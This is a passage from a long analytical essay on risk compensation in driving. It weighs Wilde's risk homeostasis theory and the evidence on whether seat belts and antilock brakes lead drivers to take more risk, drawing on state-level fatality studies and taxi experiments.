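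This is a reasonable reply. The extra travel is a real benefit, but a public-health official can still ask whether fewer people are dying. However, deaths per head have fallen too. O'Neill and Williams report that the American rate dropped by 26% between 1966 and 1987 and by another 18% in the following decade or so, for a total fall of 39%. If the rate in 1987 was near its 1927 level, it must have risen by about a third between 1927 and 1966. "No clear trend" over sixty years therefore covers a large rise and a large fall, whereas a thermostat should have kept the rate fairly level throughout.

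The ILO article says that deaths per head had shown no downward trend once periods of high unemployment, when people accept less risk, are taken into account. Wilde, in *Risk homeostasis theory and its promise for improved safety*, develops this point with data from seven countries, where deaths per head rose and fell with the economy. He attributes these swings to changes in the risk that people accept in return for the benefits of driving. The pattern is well supported. Hans Joksch found that the annual percentage change in American road deaths was about two thirds of that in industrial production. But Evans mentions a possible explanation that doesn't require a target level of risk, which is that people make more leisure trips in good times and that these trips are more dangerous than driving to work.

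### How far people correct, and what tells them to

Wilde's supporters can point to some safety measures that seem not to have reduced accidents. In a Finnish study by Kallberg (1992), which the ILO article describes, researchers randomly selected 548 km of highway for reflector posts and compared it with 586 km without them. Drivers went faster in the dark where there were posts, and accidents per kilometer did not fall and, if anything, rose. The random selection and the accident data make this good evidence. Much of the article's other evidence concerns speed alone. Drivers in New South Wales, for example, went 3.2 km/h faster for every 30 cm of extra lane width, but that doesn't show whether the wider roads were safer.

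Risk homeostasis holds only if people offset safety changes completely as a rule, not just in some cases. Evans collected 24 comparisons of a change's actual effect on safety with the effect expected if nobody altered their behavior. The results ranged from larger benefits than expected to reduced safety, with many in between. Evans placed them on this range partly by judgment and marked several as uncertain, but even these rough placements show that most were not complete offsets.

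Wilde could answer that an incomplete offset is temporary, because people may misjudge a new device at first but will eventually adjust in response to the accident rate. That answer depends on the last step of the loop, which O'Neill and Williams found absurd. A thermostat sends a signal to the furnace, but they saw no plausible way for an accident rate to lead individual drivers to take more risk. They asked whether enough motorists had studied *Accident Facts*, an annual volume of statistics, to keep the rate per head constant while total mileage rose. Wilde suggested that people might learn about accidents from the mass media.

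It is hard to see how news coverage could lead drivers to correct exactly for a change in the accident rate, though it may well affect how dangerous they think driving is. A reader who learns that deaths fell by 5% last year doesn't know how much of the fall was due to her own car, better hospitals, or other people's driving. Her own caution also has almost no effect on next year's figure. The thermometer in a house measures the air that the heater warms, but a driver can learn very little about herself from the national accident rate.

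Local feedback seems no better at keeping risk constant. The painted crosswalks that Herms studied were more dangerous than the unpainted ones over five years, so if the accident rate was correcting pedestrians' false sense of security, it was doing so slowly.

### Sweden changes sides

Wilde's best-known example is Sweden's switch from driving on the left to the right in September 1967. Road deaths and injuries fell sharply at once, although drivers' old habits might have been expected to cause more crashes. Deaths and injuries returned to their earlier level within a year, according to the account in Vrolix, though others put it at up to two years for deaths. Iceland had a similar experience when it changed sides the following year. According to Commercial Motor's *Adams* (1987), Adams said the switch had produced a "national false sense of insecurity".

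The homeostatic explanation is that Swedes overestimated the danger, drove very carefully, and relaxed when they found that the roads were less dangerous than they had thought. The initial drop is strong evidence that people respond to perceived risk and can more than offset a real increase in difficulty. Some of the drop may have had other causes, since the government also lowered speed limits for the changeover and ran an enormous information campaign.

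The return to the old accident rate is much weaker evidence that drivers have a target level of risk. Driving on the right is about as safe as driving on the left once people are used to it, so the switch's direct effect on risk was temporary. When that effect disappeared, we should expect the accident rate to go back to normal whether drivers offset all of a change in risk, half of it or none. To test homeostasis, we would need to see whether the accident rate returned to its old level after a change that made driving permanently safer or more dangerous.

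The speed of the return also fits poorly with the feedback loop. Motor insurance claims fell by about 40% and were back to normal within six weeks, much too soon for drivers to have learned of the drop from annual statistics. They more likely got used to driving on the right and stopped being afraid when nothing happened to them.

### Whether anything could refute it

If accidents stay constant after a safety measure, Wilde can say that people returned to their target level of risk, and if accidents fall permanently, he can say that the target fell. The second explanation is legitimate only if the target can be measured without looking at accidents, and Vrolix reports the complaint that Wilde did not explain how to do this. Adams, who thought the theory plausible, accepted that it was untestable for this reason and because no index covers all the losses from accidents.

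The second problem is that people can move risk from one activity to another. If seat belts save lives on the road, people may take more risks elsewhere, such as by taking up skiing. To rule this out, a researcher would have to count every kind of accident and illness that depends on how people live.

Supporters have also been generous about what counts as evidence for the theory. In *Risk homeostasis theory*, Hoyes reports a driving-simulator study in which people overcompensated on certain behaviors, and takes this as positive support. Overcompensation shows that people respond strongly, but the theory predicts a return to the old level of risk, and going past that level contradicts the prediction as much as stopping short of it. The result could still fit the theory if other behaviors made up the difference, but showing this would again require counting every behavior that affects risk.

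An experimenter can avoid some of this by setting the incentives. In another simulator experiment, 24 people each drove under a high and a low speed limit, with fines for breaking it, and paid either 50 cents or two dollars for causing an accident. They had fewer accidents when accidents cost more, but the speed limit made no difference. The researchers had expected both results if Wilde was right. However, the sample was small and the sessions lasted only ten minutes, so finding no difference is weak evidence that there was none. Wilde also counted speeding fines among the costs of risky behavior that lower the target, so he could also have explained a drop in accidents under the lower limit.

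Evidence on rewards has a similar weakness. The ILO article cites Guastello's (1991) review of more than 120 evaluations of workplace accident prevention, which found that incentives and recognition generally worked better than engineering improvements. But almost any theory of behavior predicts that people will be more careful when rewarded for it. The review's ranking also does not show that engineering achieves nothing in the long run, which is Wilde's distinctive claim.

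Evans thought the theory began with claims that data could refute, then became less testable until it was "claiming everything and nothing". He conceded that drivers might be keeping something constant internally. Someone wearing a seat belt on an Interstate today may feel about as safe as someone on a rural road in 1920. But that is a theory about feelings, and it is compatible with a tenfold fall in the risk of death. Wilde needed a version in which engineering cannot reduce deaths. That version can be tested once we choose a unit and a period for measuring deaths, and the American figures count heavily against it.

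### What else drivers might hold constant

In 1976 the Finnish psychologists Risto Näätänen and Heikki Summala proposed that drivers normally aim for no risk at all. In their *zero-risk theory*, a driver approaching a curve has some idea of how fast he could take it, and he chooses a speed far enough below that to feel no danger. He also has reasons to go faster, such as pleasure, competition and showing off. Each time he gets through safely, he learns that his speed was fine, so he tends to drive gradually faster without ever feeling at risk.

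The real risk, meanwhile, can rise steeply. Grip and the driver's own speed both vary from day to day more than he realizes, so the closer his usual speed is to the most the grip allows, the more likely he is to exceed it. Summala recommended enforced speed limits because society has already learned about this danger from many crashes, and a single driver could learn about it only through serious harm.

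Näätänen and Summala, like Wilde, would expect drivers to go faster on a better road surface. But in their theory drivers respond to the safety margin they feel, not to the accident rate, so nothing returns the number of deaths to a fixed level. A device that changes only what happens in a crash should have little effect on how people drive if they don't expect to crash.

The Irish psychologist Ray Fuller started from the idea that drivers try to avoid unpleasant experiences, which sometimes precede crashes. He later proposed that they keep the *difficulty* of driving within a comfortable range. Difficulty depends on the gap between the situation's demands and the driver's capability at that moment. Drivers can reduce the demands by slowing down or leaving more room, and they lose control if the demands exceed their capability.

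In one of Fuller's experiments, 12 army truck drivers followed another truck for 11 hours a day on four consecutive days. As they became tired, they left longer gaps. Other researchers found that people also keep a longer distance when they have passengers, who may distract them. In both cases, drivers made the task easier when they were less capable, and they could do this without any idea of their chance of dying.

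Both theories replace a number that drivers cannot observe with something they can feel, and so explain more of the evidence than homeostasis does. They are also less precise, since neither predicts what share of a new device's safety benefit drivers will offset. A researcher who measures "difficulty" only by how people drive would also soon run into the same circularity as Wilde.

### When to expect compensation

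A more practical approach is to give up on a universal percentage and ask which devices people are likely to compensate for. Hedlund proposed four conditions, which Vrolix summarizes with a rule of thumb for each:

| Condition | When it fails |
|---|---|
| The user notices the device | Someone who doesn't know about a reinforced door cannot respond to it |
| The device affects the user, physically or in how safe he feels | It leaves his task and his sense of danger as they were |
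| The user has a motive to change | He gains nothing from going faster or paying less attention |
| The user is free to change | Rules, supervision or the machine itself prevent it |

Compensation is unlikely if any one of these is missing. Drivers usually have a lot of freedom because the police cannot enforce most traffic laws closely. This helps explain why so much of the evidence for compensation comes from roads.

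Vrolix also describes Elvik's list of six factors, adapted from earlier work by the Norwegian researchers Bjørnskau and Amundsen. It overlaps with Hedlund's on whether people notice a measure and whether they gain from changing their behavior. Elvik also expects more adaptation when the engineering effect is large and when a crash would cause little material damage. Another factor is whether people were already adapting to the hazard. Drivers who have slowed down because a road is narrow will probably speed up when a highway department widens it.

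The remaining factor is whether the measure makes crashes less likely or only less harmful. Elvik expected more adaptation to measures that prevent crashes, and three other research groups that Vrolix cites reached the same conclusion. One of them, Harless and Hoffer (2003), found stronger support for offsetting with studded tires or changes in weather and lighting than with measures that reduce injuries. This is only a tendency, since Formula One drivers also responded when accidents became less likely to kill them.

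Motives also differ between people who have the same device. *Are car safety systems associated with more speeding violations*, a study of one year of national records in Israel, found that cars with certain safety systems had more speeding tickets. The researchers used parking tickets as a sign of a general readiness to break rules, and the link appeared only in the group with parking tickets. An average for all drivers would hide this difference. Perhaps the systems encouraged drivers who already liked to speed, or perhaps such drivers chose cars with different equipment.

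An engineer can use these lists to decide where to look for compensation, but not to predict how much to expect, and the lists sometimes conflict. Seat belts are a plausible candidate for compensation under Hedlund's conditions, because a driver notices the belt every time he fastens it, may feel safer with it on, and is free to drive faster. But they are a poor candidate on Elvik's list, because a belt does nothing until there is a crash.

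## Seat belts and the problem of measuring an offset

Seat belts have been central to the argument over risk compensation since Peltzman. On NHTSA's 45% estimate, belted drivers would have to crash about 82% more often to cancel the benefit. It is still unclear how much more often they crash, if at all, partly because the most detailed data on belts come only from crashes, and partly because people who wear belts differ from people who don't.

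### What crash records leave out

Researchers who simply compare belted with unbelted people in crashes may be comparing gentle crashes with violent ones. Leonard Evans avoided this in 1986 by comparing two people in the same car. Suppose that in cars where only the driver wore a belt, 58 drivers died for every 100 front-seat passengers, and that in cars where neither wore one, equal numbers of drivers and passengers died. The passengers are unbelted in both groups, so their deaths show how violent the crashes were, and the belt explains why fewer drivers died in the first group. The reduction is 42%. (The counts are invented for simplicity, but 42% is the reduction Evans found.)

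If the belt made drivers so reckless that they crashed twice as often, 116 drivers and 200 passengers in the first group would die instead of 58 and 100. The ratio would be unchanged, so the method would still give 42%, although belted drivers would be 16% more likely to die than if they had no belt. If their crashes also became more violent, the comparison would largely allow for that too, because the passenger is in the same crash. The method isolates the effect of the belt very well, but for the same reason it cannot detect a change in driving.

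A *crash-conditioned study* looks only at people who have crashed, so it measures harm per crash but not how often people crash. To estimate the full effect of seat belts from such a study, a researcher has to assume that wearing a belt doesn't change how often people crash, which is the question in dispute.

Evans's figure is still useful as an estimate of the engineering effect, which we need to calculate an offset share. But we also need to compare it with evidence that reflects how often people crash. That evidence can come from watching how people drive, or from a *population-level study*, which counts deaths among all users, including the great majority who never crashed.

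### Watching people drive

Lund and Zador (1984), in *Mandatory Belt Use and Driver Risk Taking*, observed drivers in Newfoundland before and after the province made belt use compulsory, and compared them with drivers in Nova Scotia, who were not subject to the law. Belt use rose from 16% to 77% in Newfoundland and did not change in Nova Scotia. Relative to the Nova Scotians, Newfoundlanders changed their driving only on four-lane expressways, where they slowed down. Lund and Zador concluded that risk compensation had "no merit" as an explanation of what happens to deaths and injuries after such laws.

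This is good evidence against a large offset. About six in ten drivers had started to wear a belt, and if they had also started to crash 82% more often, an observer should have seen a change in their driving. It is weaker evidence against a small offset, because a 10% rise in crashes might come from changes too slight to notice at the roadside. A new traffic law can also make drivers more wary of the police, which could explain the slower speeds and hide some compensation.

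Experiments in which the same person drives with and without a belt can detect smaller changes. Streff and Geller (1988) had people drive a go-kart around a track in two phases, and some switched between belted and unbelted after the first. In the first phase, belted drivers were no faster than unbelted ones. But in the second, drivers who had just put on a belt sped up more than those who had worn one all along. Janssen (1994) studied habitual non-users of belts in an instrumented car on real roads and found that they tended to drive faster and follow other cars more closely when belted.

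These results suggest that people respond more to the change from no belt to a belt than to the belt itself. If so, the effect may fade, and drivers who have worn belts all their lives never experience the change. But most drivers in Newfoundland did experience it, with no visible effect on ordinary roads. Perhaps volunteers notice the belt more because someone has just asked them to put it on. They also know that someone is recording them, which is why Maheshri and Winston distrust studies with cameras in cars.

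### The last people to buckle up

From the early 1970s until the first state laws in the mid-1980s, only about 14% of American drivers wore seat belts, despite a short-lived rule requiring that 1974 cars not start until the people in front had buckled up. The drivers who wore them were not typical. Science Serving Society's *Restraint-Use Laws, Use Rates, and Field Effectiveness* (1991), a chapter by Evans, describes Michigan studies in which researchers photographed approaching cars, noted whether the driver wore a belt, and used the license plate to look up the driver's record of crashes and violations.

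Evans combined these studies with data on fatal crashes to get seven comparisons. In all seven, unbelted drivers were more likely than belted drivers to be in a crash, by 28% to 86%, with an average of 53%. The differences were smallest for crashes between two vehicles, where a careless driver may hit a careful one.

We can't conclude from this that belts make people drive better, or that risk compensation doesn't exist. A cautious man may wear a belt, take slightly more risk because of it, and still drive more safely than his unbelted neighbor. But the difference between belted and unbelted drivers matters for predicting what happens when more people buckle up. Safer drivers start wearing belts first, a process Evans called *selective recruitment*, so protecting them saves fewer lives than protecting those who hold out.

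To put numbers on this, he ranked drivers from the most to the least willing to wear a belt and assumed that crash rates rise along the ranking. If a fraction u of drivers wear belts, driver deaths fall, compared with no belts at all, by

F = E × u × (1 + ku²) / (1 + k)

where E is the effect of a belt on the person wearing it and k, about 0.47, reflects the 53% difference in crash rates. Evans used 41% for E. The first half of drivers to buckle up then reduce deaths by only about 16%, and the second half bring the reduction to the full 41%.

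Laws had typically raised belt use from about 20% to about 40%. Evans calculated that this should cut deaths among the people covered by 6.7%, compared with 8.9% if all drivers were alike. Because the laws did not cover everyone on the road, he estimated that total road deaths would fall by around 3%. In a state with 400 road deaths a year, the number typically varies by about 20, or 5%, through chance alone, so nobody could detect a 3% drop in its annual figures.

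Supporters of the laws had promised much larger reductions. When these did not appear, John Adams, the geographer who popularized the risk thermostat, argued that belted drivers were taking more risks at other people's expense. Selective recruitment can explain part of the shortfall without any change in how people drive. It also predicts that later increases in belt use will save more lives than earlier ones, because the riskiest drivers are the last to start wearing belts.

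### Comparing states over time

To separate an effect of about 5% from chance, researchers need many laws that started at different times, as seat belt laws in American states did. New York's law took effect in December 1984, and by the end of 1995 every other state except New Hampshire had one. *The Effects of Mandatory Seat Belt Laws on Driving Behavior and Traffic Fatalities* (Cohen and Einav, 2003) combined death records for all states and the District of Columbia from 1983 to 1997 with surveys of belt use.

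Cohen and Einav first made a simple comparison across states and years, in which a 10% rise in belt use was associated with about 1% *more* occupant deaths per mile. This result is misleading, probably because people buckle up more where the roads or the weather are dangerous. When they compared each state only with itself over time, more belt use was associated with fewer deaths. Even this comparison is imperfect, because a state may respond to a year with many deaths by campaigning for belt use.

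So Cohen and Einav used only the part of the change in belt use that the laws could explain. This works if the laws affect deaths only through belt use, and if the timing of the laws is unrelated to trends in deaths. They found no sign that rising deaths led states to act sooner, and a government survey of how the laws passed attributed the timing to crowded legislative agendas. With this method, they estimated that a 10% rise in belt use reduced occupant deaths by about 1.3%.

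Under *primary enforcement* laws, police can stop a driver for not wearing a belt, while under *secondary enforcement* laws they can fine an unbelted driver only after stopping him for something else. Primary laws raised belt use by about 22 percentage points and cut occupant deaths by about 6%, while secondary laws raised use by 11 points and cut deaths by 4%.

Anderson, Liang and Sabia (2022), in *Mandatory Seatbelt Laws and Traffic Fatalities*, reproduced these results and added 22 more years of data, during which 21 states upgraded from secondary to primary enforcement. They found that primary laws reduced occupant deaths by 5 to 9%. The estimated effect of secondary laws was smaller and depended on the statistical model.

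They also estimated how the effect of primary laws changed over time. Occupant deaths per mile were about 5% lower in the year a law took effect and about 9% lower after four years or more. A newer method, which allows a law's effect to vary by state and year, gave 4.5% and 8%. Under risk homeostasis, the benefit should shrink over time instead.

Population-level data can sometimes also show what happens to risky groups. Carpenter and Stehr (2007) studied the effects of mandatory seat belt laws on belt use, deaths and injuries among Americans of high-school age from 1991 to 2005. According to Anderson and colleagues, they found that both kinds of law reduced teenage deaths. If belts encouraged enough reckless driving to cancel their benefit, teenagers would be an obvious group to show it.

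### Pedestrians and cyclists

Any change in deaths among people outside the car after a belt law should reflect a change in driving. Cohen and Einav list earlier studies with mixed results. A British study and an American one found more deaths among non-occupants, while a study of New Jersey found fewer deaths per accident but more accidents. Most of the earlier studies compared one place before and after one law, which makes it hard to rule out other causes.

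In a simple comparison across states and years, Cohen and Einav's data show an apparent Peltzman effect, with more belt use going with more non-occupant deaths. The effect disappears in better comparisons. Using only the changes in belt use due to the laws, they estimate that a 10% rise in use reduces non-occupant deaths by 0.4%, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. They found similar null results for pedestrians alone and for the number of accidents in a smaller set of 17 states.

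This result doesn't show that drivers failed to respond. The margin of error runs from a fall of almost 3% to a rise of about 2% in pedestrian deaths for each 10% rise in belt use. Suppose that half of all drivers wear belts, that belted drivers crash more often by a fraction b, and that pedestrian deaths rise in proportion to crashes. With a complete offset (b = 82%), the same rise in belt use would raise pedestrian deaths by about 3%, which is outside the margin. If b were 25%, the increase would be only about 1%, well within it. The estimate therefore rules out a complete offset, but not a partial offset of a third or even a half.

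Cohen and Einav also found one result they could not explain. Non-occupant deaths were about 8% higher under primary laws when they measured deaths in proportional terms, but the effect disappeared when they used the plain death rate. The 8% estimate is based on only eight states, those whose first belt law allowed primary enforcement, and proportional changes are very noisy in states with few pedestrian deaths.

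Anderson and colleagues found the same increase for the original years, but it was no longer statistically significant once they added the later data. Their main estimates show no effect on people outside the car. They report some exceptions, particularly when they give more weight to larger states. In three of four such estimates, non-occupant deaths rose after a state upgraded to primary enforcement, a result they acknowledge is consistent with risk compensation.

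Even if we take the 8% increase at face value, most of the benefit remains. The United States had about 35,000 occupant deaths and 5,000 non-occupant deaths a year in this period. A 6% fall among occupants is about 2,100 fewer deaths, and an 8% rise among non-occupants is about 400 more. The law would still save about 1,700 lives a year on balance, although pedestrians and cyclists would have a serious objection to it.

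### Why the estimates differ so much

Maheshri and Winston think most research on car safety, including most research on belts, rests on a mistake. In their model, drivers constantly trade progress along the road against the risk of a crash, while guessing what other drivers will do. Drivers also choose which car to buy, when to travel and whether to wear a belt, and all these choices depend on their attitude to risk. A researcher who looks only at crashes cannot separate the effect of the belt from the effects of their other choices.

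They do not think statistical corrections can solve this. Correcting for who ends up in the crash data requires a factor that changes whether people crash but not how badly, and they know of no convincing example. They also reject the defense that crash studies are useful to engineers and doctors anyway, calling it "an empty vessel". A car that does well in the laboratory might encourage so much risk-taking that more people die. Anyone who bases policy on crash tests would then "mistake the physics of the collision for the economics of the accident".

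To show how large the bias can be, Maheshri and Winston compare eight studies of seat belts. They summarize the four that rely on crash tests or crash records as finding reductions of 40 to 60%. The other four are population-level studies, and include Peltzman's 1975 estimate of zero and three later estimates of 4 to 9%. Maheshri and Winston summarize this second group as showing that wearing a belt reduces deaths by about 10%. They acknowledge that the studies estimate different things in different settings, but say that this cannot explain the contrast between the two groups.

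Much of the gap between the crash studies and the three later population-level studies can be explained by what they measure. The crash studies estimate how much a belt reduces the risk for someone who wears it. The later studies measure what happened to all car occupants when a state passed a law, and many of those occupants already wore belts or still didn't wear them afterward. Suppose that 100 people would die if nobody wore a belt, and that a belt cuts the risk of death by 45%. If half of all occupants wear belts, 77.5 of the 100 die. If 70% do, 68.5 die. Deaths fall by just under 12%, even though nobody drives differently and belts are as effective as the crash studies estimate.

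We can do the same calculation for the actual laws. The expected reductions below assume a 45% effect and no change in driving. The starting levels of belt use are averages across states from Cohen and Einav, and we add their estimates of how much each kind of law raised belt use.

| Change in the law | Belt use | Expected fall if drivers are alike | Expected fall with selective recruitment | Cohen and Einav | Anderson and colleagues |
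|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None to secondary | 31% to 42% | 6% | 4% | 4% | 1–4% |
| None to primary | 31% to 53% | 12% | 9% | 6% | 5–9% |
| Secondary to primary | 63% to 76% | 8% | 9% | 3%, not significant | no clear effect |

For secondary laws, the expected and measured reductions roughly agree. Primary laws produced somewhat smaller reductions than expected, and upgrades produced much smaller ones. The shortfall for upgrades is the most interesting, because these laws got more reluctant drivers to wear belts, and Evans would expect those drivers to be the riskiest and therefore to gain the most. Most, but not all, of the difference between "45%" and "about 5%" therefore comes from comparing the effect of a belt with the effect of a law.

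A closer comparison, of two estimates for the same increase in belt use, leads to the same conclusion. The federal government estimated that raising use from 68% to 90% would save 5,536 lives a year. Cohen and Einav's population-level estimate is 1,500 to 3,000. Even the top of their range is only about half the official figure, so Maheshri and Winston are right that the gap needs explaining.

Risk compensation could explain the shortfall. To account for all of it at the upper estimate, belted drivers would have to crash about 40% more often, an offset share of roughly half. The pedestrian data are too imprecise to rule this out. But Lund and Zador found no sign of such a large change among drivers in Newfoundland, and they studied the kind of people the American laws affected, those who buckled up because they had to.

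Another possibility is that the surveys overstate how much the laws changed belt use at the times when fatal crashes are most likely. Observers usually count belts in daylight, while the risk of a fatal crash peaks at night, as Science Serving Society points out. If reluctant drivers buckle up on the way to work but not on the way home from a bar, belt use will rise more in the surveys than in fatal crashes. Each percentage point of measured use will then seem to save fewer lives, even if no one drives differently.

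Selective recruitment widens the gap for an increase in belt use from 68% to 90%, because it raises the expected benefit from 14% of occupant deaths to 17%. Cohen and Einav looked for signs that an extra percentage point of belt use saves more lives when use is already high, and found none. Either the extra risk among the last people to buckle up is smaller than Evans calculated, or state data are too noisy to show its effect.

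The crash studies are probably somewhat biased too. One estimate in Maheshri and Winston's comparison, a 64% reduction, relies on police reports of who was wearing a belt. Unbelted survivors can tell the officer they were belted, but those who died cannot, so such reports will tend to exaggerate the benefit. Evans's same-car comparison is less vulnerable to another of their objections, that safer drivers are more likely to wear belts, because any crash made milder by careful driving is milder for the passenger too. Maheshri and Winston reply, correctly, that pairs in which only one person wears a belt are unusual, but they don't show that belts protect such people better than they protect others.

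Their other evidence is that American belt use rose from about 70% to about 92% between 2000 and 2023, while road deaths fell by only about 2%. They take this as a sign that belts do much less than the crash studies indicate. If belts cut the risk of death by 45% and driving did not change, we would expect deaths among car occupants to fall by about 14%.

But the 2% refers to the number of deaths, and Americans drove almost a fifth more miles in 2023 than in 2000 (about 3.3 trillion, up from 2.7 trillion, by federal estimates). Deaths per mile therefore fell by about 18%. This is the relevant measure because the state studies that Maheshri and Winston want to support also use it. The death total also includes pedestrians, cyclists and motorcyclists, whom belts don't protect.

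A fall of 18% doesn't prove that belts worked as promised either. Other improvements to cars over these years should also have reduced deaths, while phones and faster driving during the pandemic probably increased them. Maheshri and Winston acknowledge that their comparison doesn't hold other influences constant, but say it is hard to think of changes that could have hidden a large benefit from belts. More travel is one such change, and once we account for it, the record since 2000 is about as consistent with belts being fully effective as with their being half as effective.

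Maheshri and Winston also use the lower estimates to argue that states made belts compulsory too early. In a 1984 Gallup poll, nearly two thirds of the public opposed such laws, and they think that lawmakers who expected reductions of 40 to 60% may have overlooked the time and bother the laws imposed on drivers. A lawmaker who expected a belt law to halve road deaths would certainly have been wrong, because many people would ignore the law. This would have been true even if no driver sped up in response to wearing a belt.

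## Antilock brakes, where the driver can feel the benefit

Unlike seat belts, antilock brakes change how the car responds whenever the driver brakes hard. A driver who has once braked fully on a wet road and stopped in a straight line knows what they can do. If drivers offset the benefit of any safety device, we should expect them to offset the benefit of antilock brakes.

### What the brakes do

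In an emergency the average driver brakes too hard and locks the wheels. If the front wheels lock, the driver cannot steer and the car slides straight ahead. If the rear wheels lock, the car may spin. An antilock system releases the brake on any wheel that is about to lock and then reapplies it, many times a second, so the driver only has to keep pressing the pedal.

Kahane and Dang (2009), in *The Long-Term Effect of ABS in Passenger Cars and LTVs*, describe tests that NHTSA ran on 14 such vehicles between 1988 and 1991. In 494 straight-line panic stops with the system on, no vehicle turned sideways at all. With it off, on a slippery road sealant, 72 out of 88 did, 11 of them by more than 45 degrees. The effect on stopping distance was much less uniform:

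| Surface | Change in stopping distance with antilock brakes |
|---|---|
| Dry concrete | 5% shorter |
| Wet asphalt or concrete | 14% shorter |
| Wet epoxy (about as slippery as ice) | 10% shorter |
| Wet road sealant | 43% shorter |
| Gravel | 28% longer |

On gravel or loose snow, locked wheels push up a pile of material that helps to stop the car, and antilock brakes reduce this effect. On ordinary pavement, antilock brakes mainly improve control and shorten the stopping distance only modestly, though many drivers believe the shorter distance is the main benefit.

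NHTSA's test drivers were experts, but ordinary drivers can also benefit from antilock brakes. In *Comparison of the Braking Performance Achieved by Average Drivers*, 77 people of various ages tried five risky maneuvers in two cars that were identical except that only one had antilock brakes. The antilock brakes were an advantage in all five maneuvers.

Antilock brakes meet all of Hedlund's conditions for compensation, at least for a driver who has felt them work, because he can use the gain to drive faster or follow more closely and nobody stops him. Stopping distance grows with the square of speed so, leaving reaction time aside, a driver whose car stops in 14% less distance on a wet road can go about 8% faster and still stop in the same distance as before. But the grip a car needs in a curve also grows with the square of speed, so taking the same curve 8% faster requires 16% more grip,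 which antilock brakes do not provide. A driver who uses his better brakes to go faster would be about as safe as before behind other cars and less safe in curves.

### Taxis in Munich and Oslo

The German researchers Aschenbrenner and Biehl used antilock brakes to test Wilde's claim that people restore their old level of risk. They chose antilock brakes because the brakes were still rare in cars and had done well in tests. According to their report, *Improved safety through improved technical measures*, they randomly assigned a sample of Munich taxi drivers to cabs with or without antilock brakes. Vrolix describes the cabs as otherwise identical. The researchers collected accident data for 1981 to 1983, and data on acceleration, behavior and attitudes in 1985 and 1986.

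The cabs with antilock brakes had slightly more accidents than the others, though the difference was not statistically significant. Instruments recorded extreme braking more often in these cabs. Observers, whose purpose the drivers did not know, found that drivers with antilock brakes went faster, turned more sharply, kept to their lanes less accurately and left themselves less clear road ahead. They also caused more traffic conflicts, in which somebody has to act quickly to avoid a collision. Aschenbrenner and Biehl examined another year of the company's accidents and again found no overall difference, but the cabs with antilock brakes had more accidents on slippery roads, where the brakes ought to help most.

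This is the best evidence of compensation for any device on ordinary roads. Because the drivers did not choose their brakes, the result cannot come from reckless people buying better-equipped cars. (Some of the extreme braking may be mechanical, since a car that grips better slows down more sharply for the same push on the pedal.)

The accident result is weaker evidence than the driving records. German crash data had led other researchers to predict that antilock brakes on every car would prevent 10 to 15% of severe crashes. A researcher needs about 3,000 accidents in total to have a good chance of detecting a 10% difference between two equal groups of cabs, and that is a lot for one taxi company in three years. Wilde predicted no difference, but the study could easily have found none even if drivers had offset only half of the benefit. The researchers also didn't record how people drove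 until at least a year after the main accident data ended, so we can't match the sharper turns to those accidents.

In Norway, Sagberg and colleagues (1997) filmed taxis between Oslo and its airport and gave the drivers questionnaires. Vrolix reports that taxis with antilock brakes followed the vehicle ahead by 2.2 seconds on average, and those without by 2.8 seconds. At 50 mph, the difference is about 13 meters. With typical tire grip, antilock brakes shorten a stop from that speed by perhaps 2 meters on a dry road and 7 meters on a wet one, so these drivers gave up more following distance than the brakes saved in stopping distance. They still left more than the two seconds that driving instructors usually recommend. Because the study was observational, it's also possible that drivers who like to follow closely were more likely to have a cab with antilock brakes.

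Taxi drivers have more to gain from compensating than most people, because a faster trip lets them pick up the next fare sooner. They also spend all day in traffic, which gives them many more chances to learn what their brakes can do.

### Fewer collisions, more cars off the road

In 1991 the US Congress told NHTSA to consider new brake standards for cars, including a requirement for antilock brakes. By then General Motors was fitting them to most of its cars, so within a few years researchers could study crashes of cars that had them. They usually compared crashes that antilock brakes might affect with crashes that they should not affect.

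Kahane's first analysis for NHTSA, in 1994, compared the last two model years of certain cars before they got antilock brakes with the first two model years after. The earlier cars had 431 fatal run-off-road crashes and 1,021 fatal crashes with other vehicles on dry roads, a ratio of 0.42. The later cars had 463 and 858, a ratio of 0.54. If the brakes made no difference to fatal crashes with other vehicles on dry roads, fatal run-off-road crashes rose by 28%. By the same method, fatal collisions with other vehicles on wet roads fell by 24%, and fatal collisions with pedestrians, cyclists, trains and animals fell by 27%. The net effect on fatal crashes was close to zero.

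This method can detect a change in how people drive, as long as the change does not also affect the comparison crashes. Kahane looked for such a change and found little sign of it, but Evans and Gerrish (1996) found, in data from five states, that cars with antilock brakes were 23% (plus or minus 15 points) more likely to run into the back of a moving vehicle on a dry road. They suggested that drivers were following more closely or going faster. On wet roads, these cars were 32% less likely to hit the car in front but 30% more likely to be hit from behind. The increase in being hit from behind can occur without risk compensation, because a car that stops in a shorter distance leaves less room for a driver behind with ordinary brakes.

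A Swedish study had already found a shift from hitting other vehicles to running off the road, and the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety found the same 28% increase as NHTSA in American data for 1993 to 1995. NHTSA shelved the idea of requiring antilock brakes in 1996. Meanwhile, the agency, manufacturers and insurers had begun teaching drivers not to pump the pedal, with slogans such as "Stomp, stay, and steer".

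Three studies published between 2000 and 2002 then found smaller increases in run-off-road crashes, mostly no longer statistically significant, and many safety researchers concluded that the problem had gone away. Kahane and Dang point out that this was premature because the studies covered only two or three years of crashes and could easily miss a moderate increase. The studies also did not correct for airbags, which many models received at about the same time as antilock brakes. Airbags save lives when a car hits a tree head-on, and without a correction this benefit is attributed to the brakes.

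Kahane and Dang's own evaluation uses American crashes from 1995 to 2007. For passenger cars, they estimate these changes with antilock brakes:

| Type of crash | Fatal, all roads | Fatal, wet, snowy or icy roads | All crashes, all roads | All crashes, wet, snowy or icy roads |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All types | −1% | +1% | −6% | −16% |
| Running off the road | +9% | +34% | +1% | +13% |
| Hitting another vehicle, at fault | −4% | −12% | −17% | −37% |
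| Hitting a pedestrian, cyclist or animal | −13% | no change | +8% | +8% |

The increase in fatal run-off-road crashes had shrunk from 28% to 9% but was still statistically significant. The overall effect on fatal crashes was again about zero, with a margin of error from 4% fewer to 2% more. But antilock brakes clearly prevented some less serious crashes. Kahane and Dang roughly estimate that even if the brakes saved no lives, they saved $6.0 to $7.6 billion a year in damage and minor injuries, about equal to their $6.5 billion cost.

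### Why cars ran off the road

Risk compensation is an obvious explanation for why antilock brakes did so well on the test track and so poorly in fatal crashes. Smiley and Rochford found some support for it in an experiment with 80 people on a closed course. Those who had antilock brakes and had practiced hard braking drove faster than people with standard brakes. The experimenters attributed the higher speeds more to knowing about the brakes than to the practice.

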